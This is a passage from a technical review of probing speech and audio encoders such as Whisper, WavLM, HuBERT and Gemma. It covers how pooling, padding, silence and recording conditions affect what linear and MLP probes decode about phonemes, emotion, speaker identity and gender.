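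Chrupała and colleagues attribute the difference between the frame-level and pooled results to how random networks behave. An untrained recurrent network mixes each frame with its recent past, which can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to separate. Averaged over an utterance, the same random activations are close to zero and give the probe little information. Some of the trained network's advantage after pooling may therefore reflect how poorly averaging works on an untrained recurrent network rather than what training added. If averaging only shrank every vector by the same factor, larger probe weights would compensate, so rescaling the pooled activations before training the probe would show how much of the gap is due to scale. The tasks also differed, because the frame-level probe identified the sound at one moment and the pooled probe identified which sounds occurred in the whole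 utterance. They recommend using pooled analysis alongside frame-level probes, with untrained models as a baseline for both.

### What the average loses

Averaging frame vectors over time discards their order. If an activation only tracked pitch, a rise from 100 to 200 hertz and a fall from 200 to 100 would both average 150, and a probe on the averaged activation could not tell them apart. But an encoder layer computes each frame's vector from the whole window, so another activation might be high in every frame of a rising phrase, and the average would preserve that. If a probe on averaged activations can decode the direction of a pitch change at layer 12 but not at layer 4, the sequence of frames at layer 4 may still contain the direction. By layer 12, the encoder has put it into individual frames.

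Averaging over a whole clip weakens the signal from short events. For example, a half-second laugh in a six-second clip might raise a probe's score by 3 standard deviations in 25 of the 300 frames. The clip's average score would then rise by only 0.25 standard deviations. If the correlation between frames is 0.1, using this average would detect the laugh with 65% accuracy, while averaging over just those 25 frames would be almost perfect.

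*Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) shows how large this loss can be for everyday sounds. It compares eleven ways of reading out frozen audio encoders, mostly on recordings in which several sounds overlap. The simplest is a linear probe on a summary vector computed by the encoder. The most successful method learns a set of prototype vectors, compares each with every small patch of the spectrogram and keeps only the best match, so a sound that occurs once counts as much as one that lasts throughout. Across six encoders and five general sound datasets, this method beat the linear probe by an average of 14.4 points of mean average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks the correct recordings for each sound.

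The ranking of the encoders also changed. ASiT came second under the linear probe and last under the prototypes, while SSLAM rose from the middle to second place. A comparison between encoders can therefore depend on the readout. The 14.4 points don't measure the loss from mean pooling alone, because the summary vector isn't a plain average over time.

Averaging also hides differences in variability. Suppose an activation alternates between −1 and +1 in a lively voice and between −0.2 and +0.2 in a monotonous one. Both average zero, so a linear probe on the mean can't distinguish the voices better than chance, even though the individual frames clearly differ.

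### Statistics, attention and correlations

Statistics pooling adds the standard deviation of each activation over time:

σ = √[ (1/T) Σ (h_t − h̄)² ]

The probe then receives both h̄ and σ, twice as many numbers as before. In the example, σ is 1 for the lively voice and 0.2 for the monotonous one, so the probe can separate them. Okabe, Koshinaka and Shinoda (2018), in *Attentive Statistics Pooling for Deep Speaker Embedding*, argue that σ captures how a speaker's voice varies over long stretches, which a network that can use only a limited amount of past input would miss.

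Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. In the simple version that Chrupała and colleagues used, a learned vector w determines the weight of each frame:

α_t = exp(w · h_t) / Σ exp(w · h_j)

pooled vector = Σ α_t h_t

The readout as a whole is nonlinear because the weights depend on the frames. If the weights were fixed in advance, a linear probe on this vector would still give a weighted average of frame scores. With w = 1, the lively voice's frames at +1 get 88% of the weight and those at −1 get 12%, for a weighted average of 0.76. For the monotonous voice, the weights are about 60% and 40%, and the average is 0.04. Attention pooling can therefore separate two classes that have the same mean, even when the probe after it is linear. *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (2026) accordingly treats its attention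 probe as the higher-capacity alternative to a linear probe on the time average.

Correlation pooling records which activations rise and fall together. Stafylakis, Rohdin and Burget (2021), in *Speaker embeddings by modeling channel-wise correlations*, took the idea from programs that repaint a photograph in the style of another picture, where correlations between a network's features represent the style. They likened a speaker's voice to the style of an image and the sequence of speech sounds to its content. The method first projects the frames to fewer dimensions, then rescales each dimension over time to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving vectors o_t, and computes

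C = (1/T) Σ o_t o_tᵀ

Entry (i, j) of C is the correlation between dimensions i and j. Suppose two activations each alternate between −1 and +1, moving together in one class and in opposite directions in the other. Their means and standard deviations are the same in both classes, but their correlation is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second.

| Pooling | Inputs to the probe for a 1,280-number frame | Is the score an average of linear frame scores? |
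|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,280 | Yes |
| Statistics | 2,560 | Only the part based on the mean |
| Attention | 1,280, plus learned frame weights | No, because the weights depend on the frames |
| Correlation, after projection to 256 dimensions | 32,640 | No |

With more inputs, a linear probe can also memorise its training labels more easily. By Cover's counting theorem, it can fit any two-class labelling of up to 1,281 recordings with mean pooling, 2,561 with statistics pooling and 32,641 with correlation pooling. A gain from richer pooling is therefore meaningful only if it is measured on unseen recordings.

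### Comparisons on speaker and emotion

The clearest tests keep the encoder frozen and change only the pooling. Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues did this in *Extracting speaker and emotion information from self-supervised speech models via channel-wise correlations* (2022), using the large versions of HuBERT and WavLM, two encoders trained without transcripts. They followed SUPERB, a benchmark for frozen speech models, and learned a weighted mix of all layers instead of probing each one separately. The speaker classifier chose among 1,251 people, and the emotion classifier chose among anger, happiness, sadness and a neutral state.

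| Pooling | Speaker, HuBERT | Speaker, WavLM | Emotion, HuBERT | Emotion, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.3% | 93.0% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Statistics | 90.6% | 94.9% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Correlation | 95.5% | 97.7% | 68.2% | 71.4% |

Stafylakis and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the speaker information lies in the correlations, but another of their experiments complicates this. The mean and correlation versions had learned different layer weights, so the researchers copied the weights from the correlation version (trained with dropout) and froze them while retraining the mean version. Its accuracy on WavLM rose from 93.0% to 97.2%, so the choice of layers accounted for 4.2 of the 4.7 points between the two methods. Plain averages evidently held nearly all the information needed, but training with mean pooling had not found the right mix of layers. On HuBERT, the copied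 weights closed less than half the gap, raising accuracy from 89.3% to 91.7%, compared with 95.3% for correlations, so the pooling itself seems to matter more there.

The emotion results come from a single test session with two speakers in IEMOCAP, a corpus of ten actors. Kakouros, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022), in *Speech-based emotion recognition with self-supervised models using attentive channel-wise correlations*, held out each of the five sessions in turn. In their tests, moving from the mean to statistics pooling gained 3.4 points on HuBERT, compared with eight on the single session. The gain was similar on wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Plain correlation pooling was no better than statistics pooling on average.

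Combining correlations with attention raised accuracy to 73.9% on HuBERT and 75.6% on WavLM, three to five points above statistics pooling, but brought no real gain on wav2vec 2.0. These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Kakouros and colleagues explored its settings on the first session, which is also one of the five test sessions. On that session, two techniques against overfitting raised HuBERT's accuracy from 67.9% to 73.2%, a gain slightly larger than the method's 4.7-point lead over statistics pooling across all five sessions.

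Attention could plausibly help with emotion if the cues are brief. In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition Through Attentive Pooling*, Leygue, Sabourin and colleagues (2025) tested nine pooling variants on podcast recordings and measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every emotion equally. Averaging scored 0.356 and statistics pooling 0.362. Attentive statistics pooling, which combines a weighted mean and standard deviation, scored 0.388, and the best version with several sets of weights scored 0.391. Two other attention variants scored lower than plain averaging, at 0.342 and 0.351. Chrupała and colleagues similarly found that attention pooling gave more erratic results than averaging for phonemes, and they attributed this to attention pooling being harder to train.

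On average, 15% of the frames received 80% of the attention weight. Breaths, laughter and stressed vowels were over-represented among the high-weight sounds. Leygue and colleagues conclude that emotional cues are concentrated in short stretches of speech. That is plausible, but the weights show only which frames this system relied on, and the remaining frames might support a good classifier too. Their system also used a transcript and gradually retrained the encoder, so the encoder could have learned to gather emotional information into a few frames, whereas a frozen encoder might distribute it differently.

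Using the standard deviation has given mixed results in speaker recognition. Okabe and colleagues trained a whole network to compare voices and tested it on 40 new speakers. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal, was 4.70% with averaging, 4.52% with attention, 4.19% with statistics pooling and 3.85% with attentive statistics.

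Lüscher, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing And Improving Neural Speaker Embeddings for ASR*, found the opposite when they identified speakers from the training set in held-out recordings. Adding the standard deviation reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 89.9%, and from 94.3% to 90.5% when they also used attention. Yet the embeddings became slightly more useful to a speech recogniser, whose word error rate fell from 10.4% to 10.3% and 10.2%. These drops in error rate are tiny, but speaker accuracy was clearly a poor guide to usefulness for transcription. In both studies the network was trained with its pooling layer and could adapt to it, so neither result shows which pooling method recovers the most information from a frozen encoder.

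### Disordered speech

The best way to pool a recording can depend on which property is being predicted. In *Time vs. Layer*, Engert, Wagner and colleagues (2026) predicted clinical ratings of people with Parkinson's disease and other conditions that impair speech, on a scale from 1 (typical) to 7 (severe). They used a frozen wav2vec 2.0 model and either averaged its layers and then applied attentive statistics pooling across time, or averaged over time and then applied the pooling across layers. The table gives the mean squared error on 32 new speakers, using the best of four settings for each method.

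| Rating | Averages only | Attention over layers | Attention over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Imprecise consonants | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| Inappropriate silences | 0.228 | 0.214 | 0.218 |
| Harsh voice | 0.929 | 0.902 | 0.852 |
| Monotonous loudness | 0.866 | 0.831 | 0.820 |

Engert and colleagues suggest that an average over time is sufficient for intelligibility because it is a property of the whole utterance, while consonants and voice quality require attention to particular moments. Only harsh voice shows a sizeable difference between the two methods. Choosing the best setting by test error favours the attention methods, which had four tries against one for the averages. Attentive statistics also add a standard deviation, which the baseline lacks. That alone could help with loudness, since a monotonous speaker is by definition one whose loudness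 varies little. A version with the standard deviation but equal weights for all frames would separate its effect from that of attention.

Pooling also affected the comparison between layers. With plain averaging, layer 12 alone predicted harsh voice much worse than the mean of all layers did, with an error of 1.059 against 0.929. With attention over time, the lowest error for layer 12 was 0.905, against 0.852 for the mean of all layers, so the gap was less than half as large. The regression network after the pooling had hidden layers, so these are not linear probe results.

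### Padding, silence and clip length

Whisper always processes 30 seconds. A six-second clip fills 300 of the 1,500 frames, and silence added after the clip fills the rest. Let s be the mean of the speech frames, p the mean of the padded frames and f the share of frames with speech. The average over all frames is

h̄ = f s + (1 − f) p = p + f (s − p)

For the six-second clip, f is 0.2, so any difference between speakers or emotions in s shrinks to a fifth of its size. If every clip lasted six seconds and the padded frames were always the same, a linear probe could compensate with weights five times as large. When clips differ in length, no single factor can correct all of them.

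The average also depends on clip length, through f. If s and p were the same for all recordings, h̄ would move along a straight line as clips got longer, and a linear probe could recover their length. If the sad clips in a corpus lasted nine seconds on average and the angry ones six, f would average 0.3 for the sad clips and 0.2 for the angry ones, and a probe could partly tell them apart without any information about the voice.

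The usual remedy is a masked mean, which gives each real frame a mask value m_t of 1 and each padded frame 0:

z = Σ m_t h_t / Σ m_t

*Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) leaves out padding when averaging the output of a frozen WavLM encoder over time. It does this because some of its experiments delete silent stretches from the audio, and an average that included padding would depend on how much was deleted.

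The 1,200 padded frames after the speech may still contain information about the speaker or the room, because Whisper's encoder updates every frame from the whole window. Whisper's decoder can use these frames too. *NPUsper* (2026), which adapts Whisper to phone hardware with shorter windows, reports an example in which unmasking the padded positions changed the decoder's most likely output after the tenth step. A masked mean is better for measuring what the speech frames contain, but an analysis of what is available to the decoder should include the padded frames, preferably as a separate average.

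*VocSim* (2025), a benchmark for recognising the same sound across recordings, compares six ways of summarising Whisper's frames: the two averages, the maximum, a weighted average, the first frame alone and the last frame alone. It reports a relatively narrow range of results. That would fit an encoder that spreads information about the clip over many frames. But *VocSim* measures similarity between recordings and trains no classifier, so a probe could still be more sensitive to padding.

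Masking after the encoder also can't undo the effects of padding inside it. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured these effects in WavLM Base. Its first layer rescales each channel using the mean and variance over the entire input, including any added zeros, so padding changes the vectors of the real speech. Padding 500 random files to four seconds changed the activations at layer 4 by 31% of their average magnitude. Masking the padding in the later layers reduced this to 15%. They recommend running each file through the encoder at its own length, which Whisper's fixed window doesn't allow.

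Elabid and Arar's main experiment shows that real silence can be a bigger problem than padding. They trained small MLP probes to detect synthetic speech in a standard dataset where genuine recordings begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence and synthetic ones with 0.05 seconds. A classifier that used only the durations of silence had an equal error rate of 18.8%. Using only the amount of padding gave 41.6% to 48.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they trimmed the silence from the test files only, the probes' error rose by 6 to 20 points at every layer.

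A masked mean doesn't remove this shortcut, because the silence is part of the recording. Trimming the silence from both training and test files also changed the ranking of layers. With statistics pooling, the error at layer 1 rose from 3.2% to 16.0%, and layers 1 and 2 fell to near the bottom. Switching between mean and statistics pooling made little difference by comparison. Emotion and noise corpora could have similar patterns if, for example, actors paused longer before sad sentences.

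### What a study needs to report

To interpret a pooled score, readers need to know whether the average covered padding, whether the encoder processed padded input, whether the researchers trimmed silence, and how clip lengths were distributed in each class. A probe that uses only clip length and silence durations is quick to train, and its accuracy is a more useful baseline than chance. Repeating the test on clips cut to the same length shows whether the result depends on duration.

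Studies should report the pooling formula, the number of inputs to the probe, and anything learned before the probe, such as frame weights, a projection or a mix of layers. If a study calls its probe linear but uses attention pooling, it should also report a mean-pooled result, since only mean pooling gives an average of linear frame scores. A fair comparison of two pooling methods uses the same layers for both, as the WavLM speaker results show, and an untrained baseline should use the same pooling as the trained model. Reporting single-frame accuracy alongside pooled accuracy would show whether the property is easy to decode at any moment or only after averaging hundreds of frames.

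## Speaker identity and speaker traits

Researchers who report that an encoder contains speaker information may have run any of several tests. In closed-set identification, a probe picks the speaker from among the people in its training data. In verification, a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and the speakers may be absent from its training data. In trait prediction, a probe assigns a property such as gender or accent. Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others.

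A linear identification probe has one row of weights for each known person. With 40 speakers it only needs directions that keep those 40 apart, and it has no output for a stranger. A verification system turns each recording into a vector instead, for example v = Ah̄, where h̄ is the average of the frames and A is a matrix learned from other people's recordings. It accepts two recordings as the same person if

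cos(v₁, v₂) > τ

for some threshold τ. The matrix has to bring out differences between people who played no part in its training, and it has to ignore differences between two recordings of one person.

Trait probes need a speaker-disjoint split, because recognising a familiar voice is otherwise a shortcut to its gender or accent label.

### Eleven self-supervised encoders

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared 11 versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM. The Base versions have 12 Transformer layers with 768 activations per frame, the Large versions have 24 layers with 1,024, and HuBERT-XLarge has 48 layers with 1,280. At each layer, they averaged the activations across frames and trained an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 500 units. This probe is nonlinear,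 so its scores don't show what a linear probe could have recovered.

The recordings came from TextrolSpeech, which combines seven existing corpora into over 330 hours of English speech. Chiu and colleagues trained on 212,400 clips, validated on 23,603 and tested on 200. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional network below the first Transformer layer.

| Model | Speaker: best layer | Validation | Test | Gender: best layer | Validation | Test |
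|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 9 | 81.6% | 87.0% | 3 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| HuBERT Base | 4 | 71.7% | 78.5% | 3 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 0 | 81.3% | 84.0% | 7 | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus | 0 | 77.9% | 76.0% | 3 | 98.9% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | 0 | 81.8% | 80.5% | 4 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| WavLM Base-Plus | 0 | 83.6% | 83.5% | 5 | 98.8% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 5 | 94.9% | 97.0% | 18 | 99.4% | 100% |
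| HuBERT Large | 3 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 3 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 4 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 5 | 99.1% | 100% |
| WavLM Large | 4 | 98.6% | 100% | 2 | 99.2% | 100% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 7 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 8 | 99.1% | 100% |

In ten of the eleven models, speaker accuracy peaks in the first third of the layers. It then declines towards the top, although it recovers in the last layers of some of the larger models. The exception, wav2vec 2.0 Base, peaks at layer 9 of 12. Chiu and colleagues interpret the decline as the model suppressing speaker identity to represent the words.

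The exact peak layers are not very reliable. An accuracy of 80% on 200 clips has a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way, even if the clips are independent. Chiu and colleagues also appear to have picked each peak by its test accuracy, which favours layers that scored well by chance on those 200 clips. HuBERT Base scores 6.8 points higher on the test clips than on the validation clips, and this selection could explain much of the gap. For gender, test scores range only from 99.0% to 100%, a difference of two clips. Because gender accuracy is high at every layer, it matters little that the best layer is 2 in WavLM Large and 18 in wav2vec 2.0 Large.

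The gender probes were also tested only on speakers from their training set. The gender and speaker tasks used the same 200 clips, and the WavLM Large probe identified the speaker correctly in all of them, which is possible only if every test speaker was also in the training set. The gender probes may well have learned a general difference between men's and women's voices, but this test can't distinguish that from recognising individual speakers.

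The gap between Base and Large models may be due to how briefly the probes were trained, rather than to the encoders. Chiu and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data in batches of 1,024 clips, or about 208 weight updates. A score of 72% for HuBERT Base could therefore mean that speaker information is hard to decode from the encoder, or that the probe needed more training.

For comparison, they probed five networks trained specifically for verification. These identified 98.0% to 98.4% of speakers on the validation clips, no better than layer 4 of WavLM Large at 98.6%. The networks were less accurate at classifying pitch as high, normal or low, scoring 84% to 86% against 92% to 93% for the best self-supervised layers. That makes sense, because a person's pitch changes from one sentence to the next, and ignoring the change helps a network match two recordings of the same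 person. The similar identification scores don't show that WavLM Large would do as well on new speakers. Verification training makes a network less sensitive to differences between recordings of the same person, but a probe can use those differences to score higher when clips are split at random.

Chiu and colleagues also infer that the models identify speakers by combining gender, pitch and energy, since all of these peak in early layers. This inference is weak because the probe, not the model, identifies the speaker, and two properties can be easy to read at the same depth without either depending on the other. Conditional probing would be a better test, because it gives the probe pitch, energy and gender as a baseline and measures how much the layer adds.

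### Recording conditions that pass for a voice

Audiobook chapters make a useful test case because one person reads each chapter, but the same person may read several. In *S-JEPA*, Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026) used chapters to compare their new self-supervised model of the same name with HuBERT Base and WavLM Base. They averaged the frames of each model's final layer for clips from LibriSpeech's dev-clean set, then trained regularised linear probes on a random 80% of the clips.

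| Task | WavLM Base | HuBERT Base | S-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 91.1% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Gender | 96.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Chapter | 59.5% | 88.2% | 93.2% |

A probe that could identify only the speaker would choose among that speaker's chapters at chance. With equally long chapters, it would be right half the time for speakers with two chapters and a third of the time for those with three. The HuBERT and S-JEPA probes did much better, so their input must contain something that differs between chapters read by the same speaker.

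Ioannides and colleagues attribute this to prosody and recording variation. A reader who comes back on another day may sit closer to the microphone, have a different fan running, or sound more tired. But the study did not control for the words, so some of the accuracy could come from vocabulary. Each chapter has its own characters and subject, and a random split puts neighbouring sentences in both the training and test sets.

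The speaker probe can use the same cue, whatever it is, because each chapter has one reader and recognising the chapter is enough to name the speaker. The 99.7% for speakers therefore doesn't show how much the probe relies on the voice. Training on some chapters and testing on others by the same readers would show this. Ioannides and colleagues count the high chapter score as a strength of S-JEPA. It may be one for a general-purpose encoder, but it is a weakness when the task is to recognise someone who has just changed phones.

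A small example shows how a probe can confuse the microphone with the speaker. Suppose Anna's voice adds +1 to an activation and Ben's adds −1, while a headset microphone adds +2 and a laptop microphone adds −2. If Anna always uses the headset and Ben the laptop, the activation is +3 for her and −3 for him, and a probe with its boundary at zero gets every clip right. If they swap microphones, the activation is −1 for Anna and +1 for Ben, and the same probe gets every clip wrong because the microphone affects the activation more than the voice does.

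If the training data contained recordings of both people on both microphones, and a second activation m were +1 for the headset and −1 for the laptop, the probe could learn to subtract 2m from the first activation. The result would be +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben on either device. This crossed design exposes the confound and lets the probe correct for it.

Wang and colleagues decoded the telephone handset from embeddings built to recognise speakers, so microphones are a real concern. The remedy depends on which conditions a researcher can hold out with the available corpus.

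| What the test set holds out | What a high score can still rest on |
|---|---|
| Random clips | Voice, session, microphone or room |
| Whole sessions by known speakers | Voice, or a microphone and room the speaker always uses |
| Microphones, with speakers crossed over them | Voice, or a room shared by all of a speaker's recordings |
| Speakers (for traits only) | The trait, or conditions common to everyone with that label |
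| A whole corpus (for traits only) | The trait, or a bias that both corpora share |

Speaker identification requires every test speaker to appear in the training data, so a researcher can do no more than what the second and third rows describe. Merged collections such as TextrolSpeech add another shortcut. If the corpora differ in their microphones or processing, a probe can use those differences to narrow the list of possible speakers without using the voice itself. For a clip from one of the small emotional corpora, identifying the corpus leaves only a handful of actors.

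### Identity and sex in a model without an encoder

Most language models that accept audio receive it through a speech encoder, but Google's Gemma-4-12B has none. It cuts the waveform into frames of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and a single linear projection turns each frame into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The language model's 48 layers do the rest of the processing. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on all 49 sets of activations, a rare case in which researchers could examine the whole path from waveform to language.

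The experiments used TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences whose training set has 462 speakers with ten sentences each. For speaker traits, the frames were averaged over time. The activations were rescaled before training, and every probe was trained for 1,000 updates. As a control, a second probe was trained on shuffled labels at every layer. No speaker appeared in more than one fold, except in the identification task, where a probe can only recognize speakers it was trained on.

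Probes decoded speaker identity accurately only from a limited range of layers. Accuracy reached 99.7% at layer 6 and stayed within 5% of that from layer 3 to layer 8. It had dropped to 1.6% by layer 24 and was 0.4% at layer 48, against a chance level of 0.2%. Probes could decode the speaker's sex, as recorded in TIMIT's metadata, from many more layers. Macro F1 peaked at 0.998 at layer 8 and stayed within 5% of the peak from layer 1 to layer 33.

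It is less clear how well the speaker's sex can be decoded after layer 33. Rahul and colleagues report that the score is still 0.998 at the final layer, but then the near-peak range should extend to layer 48, unless the score dips after layer 33 and fully recovers. They may have repeated the peak value by mistake. The contrast with identity holds either way, since sex was still easy to decode at layer 33, while almost no identity information could be decoded by layer 24.

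Part of the contrast arises because identification is the harder task. The identification probe was trained on eight sentences from each of 462 people, while the sex probe had some 3,700 sentences for two classes. Irrelevant variation in the deeper layers would lower accuracy on identification long before it affected sex classification. The two results are also compatible. If a probe could recover only a speaker's sex at layer 48, it could do no better than random guessing among people of that sex, which would be right 2 times in 462, or 0.43%. The reported 0.4% is close to this, although it represents only about 18 correct sentences out of 4,620.

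The sex result is cleaner evidence than the near-perfect gender scores for the 11 encoders, because the test speakers were new. The 99.7% for speaker identity is weaker evidence, because TIMIT has only one recording session per speaker and the probe may have used cues from the session. Dialect was much harder to decode. On new speakers from eight American regions, the best macro F1 was 0.25, at layer 10. Always naming the largest region would score 0.035, and guessing at random would score about 0.12.

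At layer 0 of this model, pitch information is present but not linearly decodable. Rahul and colleagues predicted the logarithm of pitch from single frames and measured R², the share of the variation that the probe explains, where zero is no better than always predicting the average. R² was −0.02 at layer 0 and 0.93 at layer 4. The linear probe fails at layer 0 because inverting a waveform, by multiplying every sample by −1, leaves the pitch unchanged but changes the score from w · x + b to −w · x + b. The two scores average b whatever the pitch, so no linear rule can track pitch in both the recording and its inverted copy. Real recordings don't come in inverted pairs, but the frames begin at arbitrary points in the vibration of the voice, which has nearly the same effect.

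### Whisper's near-chance start

This explanation doesn't apply to Whisper, where Glazer and colleagues found gender accuracy of 55.5% at layer 0 and 94.6% at layer 25. Whisper's spectrogram already contains energies, which are the same for a waveform and its inverted copy. The lowest component of the voice is typically near 120 hertz for men and 200 hertz for women, so their average spectra should differ in the lowest frequency bands. Layer 0 is only two small convolutions away from the spectrogram, so it would be surprising if a linear probe could hardly tell men from women there.

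Padding is one possible cause, since Glazer and colleagues say that they average across time but not whether the average includes the padded frames. Suppose it does, and that activation a averages 1.1 in women's speech and 0.9 in men's, activation b averages 1 in everyone's speech, and both are 0 in the padding. If speech fills between 10% and 50% of the window, the average of a runs from 0.11 to 0.55 for women and from 0.09 to 0.45 for men. The ranges overlap from 0.11 to 0.45 because clip length affects the average far more than gender does.

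A linear probe could still solve this, because the difference a − b is positive for every woman and negative for every man, whatever the clip's length. But its magnitude is only 0.01 for the shortest clips and 0.05 for the longest, so the probe needs large weights to use it. A penalty on large weights, or a short training run on unscaled activations, could leave the probe near chance. Glazer and colleagues don't report these settings for the gender and accent probes. They give a penalty for a separate experiment on word categories, but they describe that experiment's input as 768 activations, whereas whisper-large-v3 has 1,280.

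Padding would also produce a rising curve. At layer 0, a padded frame well after the end of the speech is the same for every speaker. Higher up, attention can copy information about the voice into the padded frames, so an average over the whole window becomes less diluted. The curve could then rise even if the speech frames themselves were equally informative at every depth. I would not rule out the simpler reading, that the encoder makes gender more accessible as it processes the audio. The way to find out is to repeat the layer 0 probe with rescaled activations and an average over speech frames only, next to a probe on the averaged spectrogram. (The starting figure itself needs checking, since 55.5% of 500 clips would be 277.5 clips.)

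Glazer and colleagues trained an accent probe on 600 clips for each accent, and it reached 97.0% accuracy at layer 22. It identified 95.7% of Indian, 95.8% of New Zealand, 96.1% of South African and 99.2% of Welsh Valleys clips. They don't report how many speakers each accent included, or whether any speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. If the Welsh clips came from a few people or one recording project, the probe could have recognised the people or the project rather than the accent.

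This might also explain why accent accuracy is so much lower in the appendix than in the main text, if only the main text's test set contained speakers seen in training. Different training settings could also explain the gap.

### Gender from moment to moment

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence on Whisper's padded frames in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, a study of whether speech recognisers make more errors for women or for men in 19 languages. They trained a separate linear probe for gender at each of the first 1,000 frame positions in the last encoder layer of whisper-large-v3. The recordings came from Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud and may state their gender.

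Gender was easiest to decode at the start of the window. The score dropped while people were speaking, then rose again and levelled off near its initial value. The pattern was similar across languages, and it also appeared in description length, Voita and Titov's measure of effort. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels performed at chance.

Attanasio and colleagues equate the 1,000 positions with roughly ten seconds, but Whisper produces 50 frames per second, so 1,000 positions cover 20 seconds. The English clips last six seconds on average, or about 300 frames, so most of the plateau must lie in the padding. In the last layer, probes therefore decode the speaker's gender from padding frames about as well as from the first frames, and better than from the frames in which the person is talking.

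Attanasio and colleagues relate the high start to "attention sinks", initial positions to which Transformers give a large share of their attention. Differences in local content may be another reason. At position 150, one clip has a vowel, another an "s" and a third a pause, and the activations have to represent these differences, which are noise for a gender probe. The first frames often precede the speech and the padded ones follow it, so they have less local content to represent, and information the encoder has spread across the window stands out more. Averaging over many speech frames would cancel much of the noise, so the dip doesn't show that speech frames taken together contain less information about gender.

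They then compared the gender scores with recognition errors. For each language, they computed the relative gap

E = 100 × (error rate for women − error rate for men) / error rate for men

and correlated it with the average probe score over the speech part of the clips. The correlation across the 19 languages was −0.65. Women tended to fare better, relative to men, in languages where gender was easier to decode. The probe score had almost no relation to the error rate of either group taken separately.

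A gap of +20 means that women get a fifth more errors than men, and −20 means that they get a fifth fewer. The negative correlation with the signed gap therefore means that languages in which gender was easier to decode tended to have gaps more favourable to women, but not necessarily closer to zero. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that making gender harder to extract might reduce disparities. The correlation doesn't support that idea, and only an experiment that erases gender from the activations can test it.

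The 95% interval for the correlation across 19 languages runs from about −0.28 to −0.85, and related languages are not independent cases. Some languages have few speakers, such as Serbian with 11 women and 39 men, and Slovak with 13 women and 58 men. Attanasio and colleagues balanced the probing data by gender and took account of how clips were distributed over speakers, but they don't state that the training and test speakers were different people. If some speakers were in both sets, a probe may partly learn to recognize individual women in a language with only a dozen of them. Also, if they converted seconds to frames at 100 frames per second when marking the end of speech, the "speech" score for English covers about 300 frames of speech and 300 of padding.

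### Why the layer profiles disagree

The studies place gender and identity at very different depths, partly because the meaning of "layer 0" varies from one study to another.

| Study | Layer 0 | Probe on the average over time | Gender or sex | Speaker identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Output of several nonlinear convolutions on the waveform | MLP, about 208 updates | High at all layers | Best in the first third, with one exception |
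| Rahul and colleagues | One linear projection of the waveform | Linear, rescaled activations, 1,000 updates | Near its peak from layer 1 to 33 of 48 | Near its peak from layer 3 to 8 of 48 |
| Glazer and colleagues | Two convolutions on a spectrogram | Linear, settings not reported | Rises from 55.5% to a peak at layer 25 of 32 | Not tested |

A convolutional network with nonlinear steps can turn a waveform into something like energy in frequency bands before the first Transformer layer. That is probably why Chiu and colleagues found pitch most accessible at layer 0 or 1 in every model, while in Gemma a linear probe could not read it at layer 0. The same layer number can therefore follow different amounts of processing in different models.

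The probes differ enough to change the results for a single model. For HuBERT Base, Chiu and colleagues report 71.7% speaker accuracy on validation clips at the best layer, using an MLP. Ioannides and colleagues report 99.1% with a linear probe at the final layer, where identity should be harder to decode. But the linear probe classified only the 40 speakers in dev-clean, while the MLP was tested on TextrolSpeech, which has many more. The linear probe also used rescaled activations and trained for up to 2,000 iterations.

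The two studies also rank the encoders differently. WavLM Base scores ten points higher than HuBERT Base in the first study and eight points lower in the second. The choice of layer could explain this. Speaker probes on WavLM Base do best at layer 0, so comparing final layers puts it at a disadvantage that comparing best layers removes.

Training objectives should matter too. WavLM was trained partly on recordings with added noise or a second voice, which may reward keeping track of who is speaking. Gemma's upper layers help predict text, and knowing which of 462 speakers is talking is rarely useful for that. These explanations are plausible, but no two studies here differ only in training objective.

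The gender curves for Whisper and the self-supervised models are the hardest to reconcile, because Whisper's starts near chance and the others start high. Running WavLM and Whisper on the same clips would narrow down the causes, provided that both probes were tested on new speakers and used rescaled activations averaged over speech frames only. If Whisper still started near 55%, that would rule out padding and probe training as explanations, and the next step would be to examine the spectrogram input and the first convolutions.

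## Background noise and other sounds

The hum of a fan is a confound when researchers probe for the speaker, but it can also be what they want to decode. When noise is the target, the word covers at least four different properties, and each needs its own labels and has its own shortcuts.

| Target | Typical label | What a probe could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sound | Rain, siren, dog | Loudness, or the source of the recordings |
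| Level relative to speech | Signal-to-noise ratio | Total loudness of the clip |
| Recording quality | Listener ratings, or distance from a clean original | The speaker or the corpus |
| Presence of speech | Speech or no speech | The corpora that supply the two classes |

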